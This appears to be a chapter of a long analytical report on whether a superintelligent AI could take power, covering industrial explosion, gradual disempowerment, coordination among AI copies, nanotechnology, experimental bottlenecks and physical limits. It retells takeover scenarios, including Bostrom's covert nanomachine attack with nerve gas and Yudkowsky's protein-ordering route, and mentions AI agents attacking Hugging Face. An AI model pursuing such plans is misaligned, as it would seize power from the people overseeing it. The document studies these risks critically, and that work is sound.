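Many jobs benefit more from extra workers than chess does. Searching millions of lines of software for security holes is easy to divide up, and so is answering customers' emails. Designing a single machine is harder to divide, because each part has to fit the others.

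### Factories that build factories

To gain power in the physical world, AI copies running on servers would need people or machines to do work such as mining copper and assembling robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, use the term *industrial explosion* for rapid growth in which AI-run robots and factories build more robots and factories.

Today a company that doubles its machines usually needs more workers to run them, and workers can't be manufactured. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock and replaced labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

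That example comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to produce an aircraft. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself using 2017 production methods. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to other uses, it would double every 20 months.

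Economic growth has sped up sharply before. According to Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, human economies doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They expect AI systems first to direct human workers, then to run factories that build more factories without human workers, and finally to build things atom by atom. No existing technology could do that last step on an industrial scale.

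Binder acknowledges that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but argues that solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, though growth would slow to a doubling time closer to two years. He is less worried about minerals, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. This is reasonable for the long run, but in the short run a shortage could stop factories that need copper, even if copper is usually cheap, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open.

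He also doesn't expect slow sectors such as medicine and childcare to limit growth, since machines can make more machines without them. If robots couldn't do one task in twenty, he argues, people freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could still grow twentyfold. But those people would need the right skills. A former warehouse worker would need years of training to maintain the machines that print computer chips, so shortages of a few rare skills could slow growth much sooner.

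His calculation also assumes AI that can do all the work people do, and he says current systems are not close to this. Even then, total production would take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots today and too few of the machine tools needed to make them.

### Starting small

Growth like this could eventually make up for a very small start. Suppose a fully automated sector starts with 0.1% of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. After *n* years, the automated sector has grown by a factor of 2^*n* and the rest by a factor of 1.03^*n*.

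| Years | Automated sector's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 12 | 74% |

The automated sector would hardly show up in world statistics for the first five years, but it would overtake everything else in the eleventh. The growth rate matters much more than the starting point. If the sector started at a tenth of the size, it would overtake everything else only three and a half years later, but if it doubled every two years, it would not do so until the twenty-second year.

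But these figures assume that nobody else can grow as fast. If two rival sectors both doubled every year, the smaller one would stay the same fraction of the larger one. Binder points out that a two-year lead would mean four times the production, which is a large advantage in a war but not necessarily a decisive one. The power would also go first to the sector's owner, as with any profitable AI system.

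### Losing power without a fight

AI systems could also gain power without planning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence through small improvements in AI, with no hostile system and no sudden leap in ability. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could fill these roles more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed. Binder compares a state that relied on AI in this way to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

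Competition would lead people to hand decisions to AI systems. A company whose AI system approves orders in seconds takes business from one that waits for a manager, so other companies delegate the same decisions. Regulators then need AI to keep up with the companies, and politicians rely on it to understand the regulators' reports. Each decision to delegate makes sense to the person who makes it. Patel traces power to authority and trust, which people in this scenario would give to AI systems.

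*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This combination is doubtful because AI companies depend on investors, chip factories and power stations, and people who had just lost their jobs could still vote. Unrest or a financial crash could stop AI progress while people still had plenty of influence.

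Ownership is another difficulty for the theory. Shareholders do no work for a company, yet they can replace its management. If people kept that right over AI systems and could use it in practice, they would still have power, just as the master in Pettit's account has power without giving orders. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer reverse it. A hospital could dismiss its AI system in the first year and go back to its old procedures, but after twenty years it might have no staff left who knew how to run the hospital without the system.

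Gradual disempowerment also wouldn't necessarily give any AI system the power to bring about outcomes it chose. Thousands of systems could each serve a different company and together produce a result that no system or person intended.

### Would many copies act as one agent?

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would coordinate, and says in a footnote that they could email each other. He also dismisses the hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, because he thinks what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with people. That is true only if the systems side with one another against people.

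The AI systems would come from more than one developer. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used about 28% of the combined computing power of the five leading laboratories, and Google DeepMind used nearly as much. Systems from different companies would be trained differently and might have different goals, and their owners would want them to compete.

Copies of a single system have more in common, but how well they cooperate depends on what they want. Copies that all want a certain law repealed share a goal, while copies that each want to complete their own task may fight over the same computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes helped one another and sometimes got in each other's way. Copies that work for different employers for months will also build up different memories. A developer could reset them to keep them alike, but would lose what they had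 learned.

Genewein and colleagues consider two forms a society of superintelligences might take. One is a huge collective of nearly identical members that constantly share what they know, and the other is a market of very different specialists that compete for work. The collective would be much closer to a single agent, and could use its numbers in the way Karnofsky fears. The market might produce just as much, but no member could direct the rest.

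A collective can be powerful without perfect unity. Armies and companies get a great deal done even though their members have private aims. Near-identical copies of an AI could probably do better, because each could predict the others' behavior fairly well. But they would also share mistakes. A copy that checks another's work may overlook the same error, and a trick like the one Pelrine used against KataGo could defeat every copy.

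## Could it invent decisive technology without long experiments?

An AI with few copies and no factories might still prevail if it invented something decisive, such as a weapon with no known defence or a machine that could copy itself. Inventions like these normally take years of testing, which costs money and gives other people time to notice. Some writers think a superintelligence could skip most of it because its designs would work almost at once. Critics respond that progress would still be limited by how long physical tests take, a limit known as the *experimental bottleneck*.

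### Molecular manufacturing

The usual example is *molecular manufacturing*, building things by placing individual molecules exactly where a design requires them. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined *assemblers*, tiny machines that could make a vast range of products, including more assemblers. Whoever had the first few could let them multiply and would soon need no other factory.

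In Bostrom's takeover scenario, quoted in Lee's essay in Understanding AI, a superintelligence works out how to get from existing biotechnology to molecular manufacturing and secretly spreads tiny machines around the world. At a set time, they all start producing nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a faster route. An AI system improves itself until it can predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and soon has its own nanotechnology. Yudkowsky presents this as an illustration of one position in the debate, and warns that such detailed stories add many assumptions.

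The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003), from the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, calls his two objections the "fat fingers problem" and the "sticky fingers problem". The first is that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and there is no room for them at that scale. The second is that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of staying where the machine put them.

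Drexler replied in an open letter, which is on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote nanotechnology. He said he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler could work like an enzyme or a ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins), building complicated molecules by holding reactive ones in the right position. According to the institute, Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but argued that it would have to work in water. In a letter reproduced in the institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler says no scientist had been willing to endorse that argument. This account comes from Drexler and his institute, but chemists do carry out many controlled reactions without water.

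Recent experiments support Drexler on this narrow point. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon surface. Working in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, the researchers pressed the surface against a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, then pulled the surface away with the pair attached. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also stacked pairs to make short chains.

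In one sequence of four steps, each step succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time, so all four would succeed about 70% of the time. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a sequence of a hundred would succeed less than 1% of the time unless the builder could correct mistakes. A useful machine might need millions of steps. Cowie and colleagues also work for a company developing this technology, and their co-authors include two of the technology's best-known advocates. Their results make it hard to argue that controlled assembly needs water or fingers, but an assembler is a very long way off.

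### Physics from a falling apple

The number of experiments an inventor needs depends partly on how much it can learn from each one. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little evidence. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people with an average IQ of 140 receive pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and work out much of its physics from the first few. The story's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

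A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that this claim is wrong, or at least misleading. The video shows that apples fall, but not that masses attract each other. The pull between two apples is too weak to see, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a pull in the eighteenth century using a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Astronomers needed even more delicate measurements, including centuries of observations of Mercury, to show that Einstein's theory was better than Newton's. The apple and grass in titotal's own pictures are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity, so a viewer who confidently deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they came from.

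Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. An AI system could think of the right theory without any reason to believe it, and an inventor needs to know which theory to rely on. But a real superintelligence could read everything physicists have published, so it would not start from three pictures of an apple. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the aliens' physics papers and learn from their experiments before they build anything.

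Physicists have known the basic laws that govern molecules since the 1920s. Designers of molecular machines are limited mainly because they cannot solve the equations accurately for large numbers of atoms and do not know the exact makeup of their materials. Better calculation could help a great deal with the equations but would not reveal an impurity in a sample.

### Trial and error

Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb. Lee thinks most invention works like this. He is not sure that Bostrom's nanotechnology is physically possible. If it is, he expects it to take years of trial and error, and machinery as complex and expensive as that used to make advanced computer chips. An AI system would need help from many people, who would want to know what they were helping with.

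Lee put this objection to Bostrom in an interview quoted in Understanding AI. Bostrom accepted that it was a challenge but said a smarter designer could avoid much of the testing. If a structure works only when some quantity has exactly the right value, somebody has to measure that quantity. A smarter designer would see many other possible structures and choose one that works whatever the value is. Bostrom compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without measuring.

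Engineers already use this approach. They rarely build a trial bridge, because they can make every beam stronger than their calculations require. In 1945 the designers of the uranium bomb were so sure of its simple, robust mechanism that they never tested a complete bomb before the United States dropped it on Hiroshima. They did test the more delicate plutonium bomb. But both designs relied on years of measurements, and producing the bomb material took huge factories and tens of thousands of workers.

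Edison's search for a filament also supports both sides. A modern engineer would ignore nearly all of his 1,600 materials and choose tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal. But tungsten is brittle, and General Electric needed several years of experiments to make it into flexible wire. Knowing the right material in advance would have saved Edison most of his tests, but he would still have needed experiments to learn how to make the wire.

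Another set of experiments at the same nanotechnology company had a similar outcome. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a molecular tool that left carbon on a bare silicon surface in 107 of 197 attempts, but sometimes pulled a silicon atom out instead. The team's calculations could not reliably predict which would happen, partly because two of the competing bonds differed in strength by only about 0.5%. The team then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with a carbon atom, which made one of these bonds about 5% stronger, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

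The new tool illustrates Bostrom's point, because its wider margin made the exact strength of the bonds matter less. But by then Blue and colleagues had watched the first tool in hundreds of attempts. A much better designer might have started with the second tool, since the calculations showed that the first had only a narrow margin. It is unclear how often a problem would be this visible in advance.

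### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Lee's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from extra pilots when it has run out of planes. He lists five things that could similarly limit what extra intelligence achieves:

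- *Speed of the outside world*: cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- *Need for data*: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- *Intrinsic complexity*: nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- *Constraints from humans*: laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down even good inventions
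- *Physical laws*: no signal can travel faster than light, for example

Chaos and physical law set some limits that no experiment can remove. Amodei expects the other limits to weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. Researchers might learn to use cells in a dish to get results that now require live animals, or build a larger particle accelerator sooner. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold speed-up.

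Amodei's best evidence is that people often overlook discoveries they could have made. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general tool for editing genes for another 25 years. Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, and that better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

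However, the CRISPR delay was partly due to a lack of data. Biologists recognised that CRISPR was a defence against viruses only after they had sequenced enough viral DNA to find matching pieces in bacteria. Sequencing also shows that better methods can greatly reduce a bottleneck. The first human genome took 13 years, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day, but developing that capability took decades of engineering.

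### A model of the experimental bottleneck

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the bottleneck into a simple mathematical model. Hendrik Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. His model treats research as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are useful. Intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best useful hypothesis. Otherwise, the researcher picks one at random, which is useful with probability *r*. The chance that the next test is of a useful hypothesis is therefore

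π = β + (1 − β)*r*.

The speed-up from greater intelligence is the more intelligent researcher's π divided by the less intelligent researcher's π. Luuk mostly compares a "superintelligent" researcher (β = 0.9) with a "regular" one (β = 0.1).

| Share of useful hypotheses (*r*) | π for β = 0.9 | π for β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
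| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

If every hypothesis is useful, intelligence makes no difference. The advantage of intelligence grows as useful hypotheses get rarer, but it never exceeds a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, because even the regular researcher picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time.

Luuk also simulated a more complicated search, in which some discoveries depend on earlier ones and each discovery can change the value of others. The researchers start with a tenth of the relevant knowledge, and one in ten hypotheses is potentially useful. A test takes one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. In some runs, ten important steps also need slow approval from an institution. The table shows the average time until a researcher has made every discovery within reach.

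| Setting | Regular (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect choice (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Even a researcher who always chooses perfectly takes 902 units in the physical version, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Approvals slow the superintelligent researcher proportionally more than the regular one, because it spends less time on useless tests. In the digital version, approvals reduce its advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

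Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to invent decisive technology within days. If the problem is easy, ordinary researchers can solve it quickly too. If it is hard, intelligence helps much more, but each physical test still takes time. He makes an exception for purely digital problems, where tests can be almost instant.

### How much the model shows

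The roughly 96-fold gap between 902 and 9.4 mostly reflects the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. It is more informative that 902 units amount to about nine physical tests in a row. These would take about nine days if each test takes a day, or about nine years if each takes a year. We can't determine from the model which is closer to the truth for molecular manufacturing or any other technology.

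The ceiling of nine also depends on the assumption that the less intelligent researcher has β = 0.1. Luuk reports that the ceiling rises to 100 if that β is 0.009, and to 1,000 if it is 0.0009. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. A researcher with β = 0.1 needs at most about ten tests per success on average, however rare useful hypotheses are. Edison tried 1,600 materials, so if only a few were any good, his β on that problem was far below 0.1, and someone who chose perfectly could have needed far fewer than one-ninth as many tests.

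Luuk's simulation also runs one test at a time. Suppose instead that both researchers can run 20 tests at once, with a tenth of the hypotheses useful. The regular researcher has a 19% chance of success with each test, so the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.81^20, or more than 98%. The superintelligent researcher can do only slightly better. Parallel tests can therefore make up for a lack of insight, and they favour whoever has the most laboratories. At first, people and companies would have more laboratories than a new AI system. Luuk adds that parallel tests do not shorten a chain in which each test depends on the last.

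Faster tests would shorten such a chain, but the model holds the time per test fixed, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. Suppose an invention needs ten tests in a row at 100 units of time each, or 1,000 units in total. If simulations taking one unit each could replace eight of them, the total would fall to 208 units, making the work almost five times faster. The two remaining tests would take nearly all of that time. Luuk replies that researchers have to test a new method before they can trust it, but he accepts that the method could then make later tests much faster.

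Luuk's tests also give only a yes or no, while a real experiment can answer many questions at once. Biologists can switch off thousands of genes in a single experiment, a different one in each group of cells, and see which cells survive. Luuk thinks richer results would make little difference because his perfect researcher already wastes almost no tests. But that researcher still needs a separate test for each discovery, while one well-designed experiment might produce several.

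Together, these omissions make a speed-up of much more than ninefold quite possible. Experiments would still be necessary, since simulations and new instruments also depend on measurements.

### Where checking is quick

AI has progressed especially fast in mathematics and programming, where tests are quick. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof had learned by attempting millions of problems while proof-checking software marked its answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard a year later, and by late 2026 they were writing hundreds of mathematics research papers. Programmers can similarly find out within seconds whether a piece of code passes its tests.

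Predicting protein structures is an example of how AI can replace slow experiments. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold can usually predict it in minutes or hours. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out over about fifty years. AlphaFold made much better use of those experiments than people had.

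In Yudkowsky's scenario, molecular nanotechnology arrives soon after an AI system can predict protein structures. AlphaFold made that possible for many proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that predicting the shapes of natural proteins was one of the easier steps. A designer also has to find new proteins that do a particular job, and researchers still test those in laboratories. AlphaFold's example doesn't refute the scenario, because the scenario's AI system is far more generally intelligent.

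It can be hard to tell how much AI contributed to a laboratory discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Even if Claude's contribution was important, the case is poor evidence that an AI could have made the discovery without the group's earlier work.

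Some existing technologies are dangerous enough that a hostile AI system might not need to discover anything. It would still need people or robots able to carry out known procedures. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. In summer 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the full set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

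The models in that trial were more than a year old by October 2026, and no comparable trial has tested newer ones. A superintelligence would give much better instructions and could hire experienced technicians instead of novices. But written advice from models that did well on biology exams did not make most beginners competent at lab work. A system without its own robots would still depend on the skill and willingness of the people it hired.

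## What do physics, computation and chaos put out of reach?

Better simulations and instruments could shorten many experiments, but some limits apply to any mind, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds: the laws of physics, the time real events take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, problems that need too much computation, and questions that no procedure can answer. Scientists understand many of these limits precisely, but it is less clear whether any would keep a superintelligence from gaining power.

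### Light and heat

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and no signal can go faster. A typical processor completes about three billion steps a second, so light covers only 10 centimetres in the time each step takes. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, long enough for the processor to complete 200 million steps. The parts of a superintelligence spread over several continents would therefore each do a great deal of computing between messages from the others. The delay would hardly matter when it dealt with people, who need about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light.

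Computation also takes energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one *bit*, a single 0 or 1, must release at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum energy = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, or 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, supplies 10^9 joules a second. It would therefore allow

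10^9 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second.

Present chips come nowhere near this. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules each. If one operation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times the minimum. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how much computing it does, and estimates differ by factors of thousands, but a common middle figure is also 10^15 operations a second. On these assumptions, a gigawatt could power the following:

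| Hardware | Computing power, in human brains |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1.4 million |
| Human brains | 50 million |
| Computers at Landauer's limit | 350 billion |

The last figure, for a single power station, is more than forty times the world's population. Cooling a computer lowers even Landauer's limit, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

Industry has much less room to save energy than computing does. A steelworks that starts from iron ore uses only about two to three times the minimum energy that the chemistry requires. A perfect engineer might halve its fuel use but could never cut it a thousandfold. So a superintelligence might greatly reduce the energy its own thinking takes, but its factories would still need a large part of the energy that ours do.

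### Problems that grow too fast

Some problems are easy to state but need an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest round trip through a set of stops. With 20 stops there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and with 30 there are about 4 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion routes a second would get through every route for 20 stops in less than a tenth of a second, but would need 140,000 years for 30 stops. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more stops in the same time.

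Cleverer methods can rule out most routes without checking them. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Other researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of 85 years of computing on a single computer. But every known method that guarantees the best route becomes impractically slow on the hardest cases. The general question, which computer scientists call *P versus NP*, is whether there is always a quick way to find an answer that is quick to check. Most computer scientists think there isn't, but nobody has proved it.

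Researchers can be wrong about the limits of computation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. According to the *exponential time hypothesis*, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of choices. Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler disproof, for which they used ChatGPT extensively.

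The new method is still far too slow to make hard cases easy. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gives its running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* choices. For a million choices, √log *n* is only about 3.7, so the number of steps still has more than 100,000 digits, ignoring constant factors. The P versus NP question also remains open.

AI systems are establishing limits as well as removing them. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that it had found the lowest possible growth rate for the work needed to multiply square tables of numbers as the tables get larger. AI systems perform this operation constantly. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI's result would reduce this to about 4.8 for large tables.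 It also includes a proof that no method using ordinary arithmetic can have a lower growth rate, so if the proof is right, even a superintelligence couldn't find such a method.

Other questions have no general method of solution. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

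A related puzzle is to find the largest number of steps that an idealised computer with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. For five states the answer is 47,176,870. According to a result that Aaronson reported in October 2026, the answer for 230 states cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A superintelligence that reasoned from those axioms could not prove it, but knowing the answer seems unlikely to make anyone more powerful.

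### Do hard problems make intelligence less useful?

Some critics infer from these results that a more intelligent machine would gain little. Gwern quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, Naam says, an AI system twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the system could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

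CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a better version of the argument in a blog post. Chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, self-improvement might bring steady progress but no explosion. This is a reasonable doubt about the speed of progress, but steady progress still took chess programs from losing to grandmasters to beating the world champion nearly every time.

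Gwern mainly replies that the theorems usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, which people seldom need. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A small advantage can also matter a great deal in competition. A shipping company that plans its routes 1% or 2% more efficiently may be far more profitable than its rivals, because profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent. Gwern also quotes an older remark by Aaronson that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as their rough methods were better than ours.

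Encryption is an important exception, since its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. It could protect people's secrets even from a very intelligent attacker. However, nobody has proved that the codes used every day on the internet are hard to break, and Aaronson has heard that AI companies are now testing whether their latest models can break important ones. An attacker can also get secrets without breaking the code. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as stealing keys, tapping cables and intercepting computers in the post.

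### Chaos

In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size *E*. If the first measurement is wrong by *e*, the forecast lasts

log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Halving the initial error extends a forecast by one day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty.

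Better measurement helps even less with the weather, because errors about small features grow faster than errors about large ones. An error about a single cloud can double within an hour, while an error about a storm system may take days. If the first improvement in measurement extended forecasts by seven days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 14 days. Meteorologists usually put the real limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on past weather at the same place does better. Even a perfect forecaster might therefore gain only a few days on present methods.

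Heninger and Johnson assume a superintelligence with unlimited computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics would prevent it from measuring every atom exactly, and in a chaotic system even tiny errors eventually grow large enough to matter. Averages are often easier to predict. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

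The human brain may be chaotic too. Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, though it is unknown whether this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable, which would make it harder to control a person precisely for a long time. A commenter replies that people are easy to manipulate anyway. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support both views. AI systems changed people's opinions without predicting their thoughts weeks ahead, but most of the change had disappeared months later.

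### Steering instead of predicting

Other commenters object that an intelligent agent can intervene in a system as well as predict it. Gwern quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but an expert keeps it within reach of the flippers. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so computers correct their course many times a second. Instability can even help, because a small push has a large effect.

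An agent can also choose plans that don't need a long forecast. For example, a farmer with a full reservoir can water crops without knowing when it will rain.

But one commenter points out that a chaotic system soon stops doing what an agent wants once the agent loses contact with it. A superintelligence therefore could not start a long chain of events in such a system, leave it alone and count on a particular result years later. It would have to keep intervening, which would give people more chances to notice and respond.

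A superintelligence's opponents could also steer events, or make themselves unpredictable. Nobody, however intelligent, can gain an advantage at rock-paper-scissors over a player who rolls a die to choose each move.

### Forecasting world events

Weather forecasting has a two-week limit, but no similar limit is known for elections, wars or markets. The best evidence on how far ahead such events can be predicted comes from forecasting tournaments, whose most accurate human entrants are called *superforecasters*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. Among people, at least, greater skill can make it possible to predict events about five times as far ahead with the same reliability.

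AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from July 2026. ForecastBench takes some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

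The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the two kinds of question overlap. One market question, for example, was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

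In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. It says AI's main advantage is speed, since an AI system can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

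Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, in Astral Codex Ten, discusses whether AI systems will stop near this level or go far beyond it. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on box office takings, which could mean that little more is predictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, so sport is a poor guide to other events. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

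Predicting what would happen *if* one took a certain action is more useful for gaining power than predicting what will happen anyway. AI systems have not yet shown that they can make such conditional predictions as well as the best people. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters.

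### What the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues concede that their list doesn't make it easy to predict whether an ASI could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. No known law forbids any of these, but that doesn't mean that anyone could achieve them with the time, energy and information available. The same is true of taking control of a country, which many people have done without long-range weather forecasts or solutions to hard routing problems.

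## Could people, states and other AI systems hold it in check?

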